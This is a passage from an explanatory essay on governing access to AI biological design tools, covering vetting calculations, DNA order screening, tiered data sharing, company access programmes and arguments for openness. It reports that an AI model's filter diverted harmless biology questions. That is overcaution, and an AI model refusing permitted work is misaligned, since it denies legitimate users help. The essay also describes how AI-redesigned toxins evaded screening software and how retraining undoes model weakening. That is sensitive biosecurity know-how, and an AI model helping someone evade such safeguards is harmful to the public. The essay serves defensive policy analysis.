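| Weaker version with 80% of the benefit and a tenth of the harm | 752 | 500 | 252 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best pass mark now admits only about 55% of honest applicants, compared with 82% when the harm was smaller and cumulative. If one of the ten misusers can imitate an honest applicant perfectly, that person passes as often as an honest applicant does, and the expected harm exceeds the benefit at every pass mark. The holder then has to limit access to people it already knows, weaken the capability or withhold it.

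Shrinking the group isn't enough if recipients can later turn to misuse or leak access. At the monthly rate of 0.01% used earlier for each, the narrow programme would have about 0.37 misusers on average over ten months, causing 1,850 units of harm against a benefit of 200. Both rates would have to be about 12 times lower for the programme to break even. A weaker version limits the harm whoever ends up with it, and it also works well with stricter vetting. Combining it with two independent tests gives a total of about 665, more than any single option in the table.

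### Observation, copying and time to prepare

Auditing can still help against one-shot harm if a misuser has to prepare where the holder can see. Suppose an attack takes three months of visible preparation and each monthly audit has a 50% chance of catching it. Then one attack in eight succeeds. With the original vetting and 5,000 units at stake, the expected total rises from −4,059.5 to 315.5. Nuclear inspections are likewise worthwhile because a state needs time to make a bomb.

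If the holder can't observe how a capability is used, audits won't find misuse, penalties won't deter it, and a trial period with no detected misuse proves little, so more depends on vetting. But misuse often also requires a step that a third party can check, such as a purchase or a delivery, and checking that step can be more effective than asking applicants more questions.

The easier a capability is to copy, the sooner its holder loses control of it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer effectively control how they are used. If it hosts the model instead, it can still restrict or withdraw access, though this limits the capability's spread only until another supplier releases an equivalent. Missiles and reactors are harder to copy, so buy-backs, terms of return and agreements among suppliers have more time to work.

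The last feature determines whether a restriction prevents harm or only postpones it. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks or months, so giving them early access can provide lasting protection. A vaccine takes longer because someone has to develop, test and manufacture it, then persuade people to take it. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which were unusually fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first major authorisations in Western countries. When defences take that long, a three-month head start achieves little unless much of the work is already under way.

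### Biological design tools

Biological design tools combine several of the difficult features. A contagious pathogen could keep spreading after a single release, even if the developer closed the account used to help design it. Many tools are free to download, and the developer can observe requests only if it hosts the tool. Even then, it can't see what happens in the user's laboratory.

Biological foundation models also can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so controls outside the model must provide most of the protection, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The paper recommends several layers of protection because none is sufficient alone.

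Developers can try to weaken a model before releasing it. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that one team excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants from the training data of an open genome model, which has designed viruses that infect bacteria. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Scientific American reports that others have already adapted this model for different tasks, and researchers have shown that additional training can restore abilities that developers tried to leave out. Some researchers are working on ways to make this harder. For now, developers who publish a weakened model should assume that a skilled user could undo at least part of the weakening.

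### Screening orders for DNA

A biological design on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it. Researchers usually order the DNA they need from specialised companies, many of which screen orders for dangerous sequences. Most software misuse faces no such checkpoint.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) tested whether AI could get around that checkpoint. A team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to generate about 76,000 designs based on 72 known harmful proteins (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*), then ran the sequences through the screening software. The software caught nearly all of the originals but missed many of the redesigned versions. One tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to *Science*'s news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?*.

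The team then worked with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations to repair the screening tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account of the project by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that the repaired tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work, based on computer predictions. The team made none of the proteins, so the study shows that the tools had a gap but not how many of the missed designs were dangerous. Later laboratory tests of redesigned proteins gave mixed results.

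In the one-shot example, suppose that every misuser who gets through vetting must also order DNA, and that a flagged order stops them for good. If screening catches 97% of dangerous orders, expected harm falls from 5,000 units to 150, and the total rises to about 790. If every supplier used a tool that missed 75% of dangerous orders, the total would be about −2,810. Repairing the screening tools could therefore matter more than any plausible improvement in vetting, although a real misuser might not stop after one refusal.

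The calculation also assumes that every supplier screens orders. If more than about 16% of misusers could find one that doesn't, the programme would again do more harm than good. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Screening remains largely voluntary in the United States, though a bill introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in January 2026 would require it of private companies. The European Union is considering a similar requirement, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, and could adopt it in 2027.

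American rules could have a wide reach, because the United States buys roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. But Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules based on lists of known dangerous sequences may soon be out of date. Cost is another obstacle. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a customer has a legitimate reason to buy a flagged sequence. That is little for a public-health measure, but it can put suppliers that pay it at a disadvantage to those that don't.

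### Sharing the study's data

The study was itself a dangerous capability, because a full account of what the software had missed could have helped someone evade it. The team kept the problem secret while it spent ten months developing repairs, and published only after suppliers had widely adopted them. This gave defenders a head start, as happens when software researchers report a flaw privately.

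*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The team had consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations about what to disclose. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could check and extend the work, while others wanted to withhold more.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the tiered system they settled on. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the data and code and sorts them by potential hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers who want access state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. As far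 as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement.

Since IBBIS can't take back what a recipient has learned, it must rely mainly on vetting recipients and releasing no more than each project needs. The system also handles commitment better than most access programmes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and the rules allow another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. IBBIS can also release material once the danger has passed, since information about a flaw is much less useful to attackers after the flaw has been repaired.

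It is harder to tell how well the committee chooses. A dishonest scientist with a real post and a plausible project could probably pass, as Bruce Ivins would have if the FBI was right about him. The arrangement works best for a small number of specialists and would be slow for a popular design tool with thousands of users.

### Managed access to tools and data

In full, Carter and Butchello's framework for the tools themselves has four risk levels and asks for less proof from users who accept hosted access:

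| Risk level | Hosted access | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | Everyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same users, if they have a reason to need the tool |
| High | The same users, if they have a reason to need the tool | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires it |

The checks become stricter as the risk rises. A university email address may be enough for the full version of a low-risk tool. For a high-risk one, the developer might also check the applicant's identity document and publications, read the grant paperwork and call a colleague who knows the project.

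Above the lowest level, this system counts hosting as equivalent to one level of vetting. That is sensible if the host blocks dangerous requests before answering them, but too generous if the host only reviews its records once a month, because the user keeps any design the tool has already produced. For one-shot harm, monitoring has to work before the user receives the answer.

Yassif, Teran and Palmer, in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, describe an early attempt at this for tools that design proteins to bind to other proteins. Their method checks what the user wants the new protein to bind to, because the design itself may be unlike any known protein. The method is still a proof of concept and covers only this kind of tool.

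Other researchers want to control the data that developers use to train such models. More than 100 have endorsed a framework that would treat certain data about infectious diseases much like sensitive health records but keep most data open, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). This approach is attractive because it takes effect before there is a model to copy, though it can't affect data that are already public.

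It could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that the framework might have restricted much of the early laboratory research on the virus. Scientists around the world needed those results within days. Any such scheme should have an emergency procedure for opening relevant data quickly, with someone on call to approve access.

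### What AI companies do in 2026

The large AI companies have gone further than most developers of specialised tools. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first qualified customers. To qualify, organisations must be doing legitimate research to improve human health and have strong security. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate programme for vetted organisations that want to use its general models for biology.

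It also gives priority to defenders. OpenAI pays for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind to work on tools that help society prepare for an outbreak, under *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Biological defences take so long to build that this work has to start well before anyone knows which threat will come.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it sent almost all biology questions to an older, weaker model, because its tests had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Users complained that Fable 5 wouldn't answer harmless questions. In August, the company rewrote the rules for its filters and cut these diversions by about 85%, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Requests for professional research in areas such as virology still went to the weaker model. Developing a live vaccine can require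 growing the pathogen it protects against, so a filter can't easily tell beneficial research from harmful research by its subject.

Anthropic vets researchers through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it set up with the US government and describes in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Approved professionals can use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer limits on biology. When Anthropic announced it, only a set of US organisations had access. Vetted life scientists can now use its successor too, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

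Less skilled people gain considerably from using a general model to operate open tools. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, working with open-source design tools, produced proteins that bound to their targets nearly half the time across 12 targets, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. Restricting a general model can therefore limit what less skilled people do with an open tool, at least until open general models catch up. But someone with the expertise to use the tool without a general model faces almost no safeguards.

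### The case for open tools

Many protein designers think the benefits of openness outweigh the danger. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) sets out their argument. The tools that pose the danger can also produce antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments, and many scientists expect them to help defenders more than attackers. Anyone planning harm would still have to make and test a pathogen, which AI does not make easy. Poorly designed restrictions would most hurt researchers with little money, because they depend on free software.

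The evidence on physical barriers is mixed. In one set of experiments, people with minimal training using leading language models matched or beat PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting virology procedures. In another study, novices with such models did not perform significantly better at laboratory tasks than those using ordinary internet resources. Knowing what to do is evidently easier than doing it, but these results are weak evidence of what experts could do. Mehta and Hopkins also point out that automated laboratories could reduce the need for practical skill.

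The number of people who would try matters just as much. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins. Suppose only one user in 100,000 is a capable misuser, and each would do 5,000 units of harm. For every 1,000 users, open access then gives an expected total of about 950. Vetting with the original error rates gives about 945, because it loses slightly more benefit through false refusals than it prevents in harm. If each misuser would do 50,000 units of harm instead, open access gives only about 500 and vetting about 900.

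So the advocates of openness could be right about most tools but wrong about a few. Diggans's observation comes from a period when making a dangerous protein took rare expertise, and better tools could attract people who would previously have failed. Where the worst outcome is a pandemic, even a very small number of misusers justifies vetting. A program that only predicts whether two proteins will interact doesn't carry that risk, so registering its users would waste time.

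The objection about poorer researchers is strong at any level of risk. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour established institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automatic check to assess applications. Hosted access can partly offset the disadvantage for poorer researchers, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install the model. But a small university laboratory may not be able to keep a service and a vetting process running after the student who built the tool leaves. Carter and Butchello recommend that research funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access responsibly. Without that support, many developers will probably keep publishing the weights because it is the cheapest option, even though it is the only one they can't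 reverse.
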